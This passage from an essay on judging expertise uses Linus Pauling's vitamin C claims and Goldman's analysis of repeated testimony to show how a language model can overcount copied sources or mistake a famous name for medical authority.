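*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes judging the testifiers, as Goldman does, from trying to settle the issue oneself, which it considers extremely unpromising for a layperson. Unlike most laypeople, a language model may have read the trials as well as the commentary. But models can overlook impossible statistics, as the workplace chat experiment found, so it makes sense for them to report what specialists concluded alongside their own reading.

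### When repetition adds nothing

Counting how many people agree is risky because some of them may be repeating each other. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If X makes a claim and Y then makes it too, the two statements together multiply the odds that the claim is true by:

[P(X makes it, if true) / P(X makes it, if false)] × [P(Y repeats it, if true) / P(Y repeats it, if false)]

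The second fraction is conditional on X having already made the claim. If Y is equally likely to repeat X's claim whether it is true or false, that fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. This holds even if Y repeats only some of what X says. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

Suppose a source is right 60 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. One statement from it multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. If the claim appears on ten web pages, the correct multiplier depends on how the other nine came to include it. The last column assumes the claim started with a 10 per cent probability of being true.

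| How the other nine pages came to include the claim | Multiplier per extra page | Total multiplier | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied it regardless of whether it was true | 1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Each repeats 80% of true claims and 60% of false ones | 1.33 | 20 | 69% |
| Judged it independently, each with 60% accuracy | 1.5 | 58 | 86% |

A model that counted ten copies as ten independent reports would therefore accept a claim that is still probably false. The middle row describes pages whose writers do some checking of their own and whose errors are independent given the truth. Copying can then carry information, because the writers copy selectively. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, goes further and argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that his proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Even so, a reader needs some reason to think a repeated claim was checked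 before it was repeated, or they shouldn't count it again.

The research on vitamin C needs the same care because the Cochrane review, the article by Douglas and Hemilä, the paper on bias in medicine and a 2023 analysis, *Vitamin C reduces the severity of common colds*, come from overlapping groups of authors and draw on many of the same trials. A search that returned all four would have found largely one body of evidence. Their emphasis also differs. Douglas and Hemilä doubted that slightly shorter colds matter much in practice, while according to the 2023 analysis, later trials supported Pauling's conclusions about the amount of illness that colds cause.

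The same reasoning applies to a speaker and the speaker's evidence. Pauling's belief about colds rested partly on his four trials. Someone who has read those trials shouldn't also give Pauling's opinion full weight, because that would count the trials twice. His opinion adds only whatever skill he had in interpreting them and any other evidence he had.

### Three routes to a false answer

Famous people's claims spread, so a model may read them many times in training. Douglas and Hemilä credit Pauling's campaigning in the 1970s with starting public interest in vitamin C that was still high in 2005. Two decades later, *Market analysis of vitamin C-containing dietary supplements in Germany and the USA* still described the belief that vitamin C helps prevent or cure colds as a common myth. Much of the text that repeats this belief presumably doesn't mention Pauling, so a model can't discount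 it on the grounds that he was a chemist. But Pauling's fame also encouraged researchers to test the claim, and Cochrane counts more than two dozen trials that followed. Training text should therefore contain the correction too, though perhaps less often than the claim.

A search result can also lead a model to a false answer. A supplement shop might describe Pauling as "a two-time Nobel Prize winner" without saying what the prizes were for. The description is accurate, but a model that responds to rank, as many did in the endorsement experiments, could treat the prizes as a medical qualification. Knowing that Pauling was a chemist would help only if the model used that knowledge when deciding how much to trust the page.

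The remaining route starts with a question about the authority. "Pauling believed that vitamin C prevents colds" accurately reports a claim that is false for most people. "Pauling showed that vitamin C prevents colds" endorses the claim, because a person can only show what is true. "Discovered" and "proved" also imply that the claim is true, while "argued" and "believed" do not. A model can also go from reporting a claim to endorsing it between answers. If a user asks what Pauling recommended and then asks how much vitamin C to take, a model that just repeats Pauling's dose is giving his advice as its own.

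Models can often internally separate what a person believed from what is true, as in the role-playing experiment with Aristotle. It is also a mistake for a model to refuse to describe Pauling's view, or to distort it, because the view was wrong. A historian who asks what Pauling believed needs an accurate answer.

These routes need different remedies. Teaching a model to check a speaker's field would help with the shop's page but not with an unsigned claim from the training text. Choosing verbs carefully would keep a model from endorsing a claim by accident, but it wouldn't correct a model that already believed the claim.

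### One question, three answers

Suppose a healthy adult asks: "Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and said vitamin C prevents colds. Should I take it every day?"

A deferential answer might be: "Yes. Pauling, one of the greatest scientists of the twentieth century, showed that high doses of vitamin C prevent colds." This answer treats his prizes as evidence about medicine, and the word "showed" presents his opinion as a fact even though the trials contradict it.

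A dismissive answer might be: "No. Pauling was a chemist with no expertise in medicine, and doctors debunked his ideas long ago. Vitamin C does nothing for colds." The recommendation is reasonable, but the last sentence is false. Regular vitamin C shortens colds slightly and seems to prevent many of them in people under extreme physical stress. The argument is also poor, because Pauling's profession doesn't settle whether the vitamin works. The same reasoning would have been grounds to reject Alvarez's asteroid hypothesis, since he was a physicist.

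A well-reasoned answer might be: "Probably not, if your aim is to catch fewer colds. Pauling argued that large doses prevent them, but his prizes were for chemistry and peace, so they are little evidence of whether the treatment works. He relied on a few early trials. Later trials with more than 10,000 people found that daily vitamin C makes little or no difference to how many people catch a cold. It shortens adults' colds by about 8 per cent, or roughly half a day off a week-long cold. Starting after you fall ill hasn't reliably helped. People doing something like a marathon may be an exception, because small trials found that it halved their risk of catching a cold. The specialists who reviewed the trials don't recommend taking it routinely, though they consider it cheap and safe enough to try."

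This answer identifies who made the claim and the extent of his expertise, but most of it covers the evidence and the specialists' conclusion. Its advice would be the same without Pauling's name. It also makes the size of the effect clear. If 50 out of 100 people would otherwise catch a cold during the winter, a 3 per cent reduction in risk lowers the number to 48 or 49.

If the user had asked only what Pauling thought, the model could have answered in one sentence. Adding a sentence about the later trials would still be sensible, since someone who asks about a health claim may plan to act on it.

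The same approach should not always end in a correction. In 1980, it would have raised a listener's confidence in the asteroid theory without presenting the theory as settled.

### Blurred fields, credentials and shared errors

All this assumes that a model can tell where a field ends. Ballantyne admits that fields have blurred edges, and cites the extinction of the dinosaurs as a "hybridized" question, one that needs evidence or skills from several fields. Noahpinion asks who has the right to assign such territory to particular experts. Dividing the question often helps. Pauling's knowledge of chemistry was relevant to how vitamin C reacts in the body, but much less relevant to whether people who take it get fewer colds. Alvarez knew how to measure tiny traces of an element, but not how to interpret fossils.

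Dividing the question also helps identify which specialists to consult. In the debate over the asteroid, vertebrate palaeontologists were almost unanimously opposed at first, while most geochemists and planetary geologists were sympathetic, so "experts rejected the theory" would have been a misleading summary. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders can justify their judgements more often than most philosophers think, but only if they also have a good sense of how and to whom to defer.

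Credentials are also an imperfect guide. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because institutions award them to people who have mastered the methods and accept the basic facts that the institution already endorses. A credential is therefore only as informative as the field behind it. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi asks why anyone should assume that an expert's judgement is evidence at all. Under the updating rule, whether it is evidence depends on how accurate the expert is on such questions. A credential helps estimate that accuracy when nobody has measured it, and a model should give it less weight when a relevant track record is available.

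The hardest problem for a layperson is an error that a whole field shares. If every specialist learned the same mistake from the same teachers, their agreement is no more informative than that of the ten copied web pages. The paper on vitamin C and mainstream medicine accuses doctors of such a bias. Some of Alvarez's critics objected to his profession. *Science observed* describes the first reception of the impact theory as generally sceptical, although researchers from distant disciplines soon formed teams to investigate it.

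But anyone whose theory specialists reject can accuse them of sharing a bias, so the accusation needs evidence of its own. The best evidence comes from tests whose results don't depend on what the specialists already believe, such as a placebo-controlled trial or the discovery of a crater. It also matters what a test has ruled out. The two randomised cancer trials were good evidence against oral vitamin C as a treatment, but much weaker evidence about giving it intravenously. A truthful answer would say that oral vitamin C failed in trials and that intravenous vitamin C remains unproven, whether or not the user mentions Pauling.
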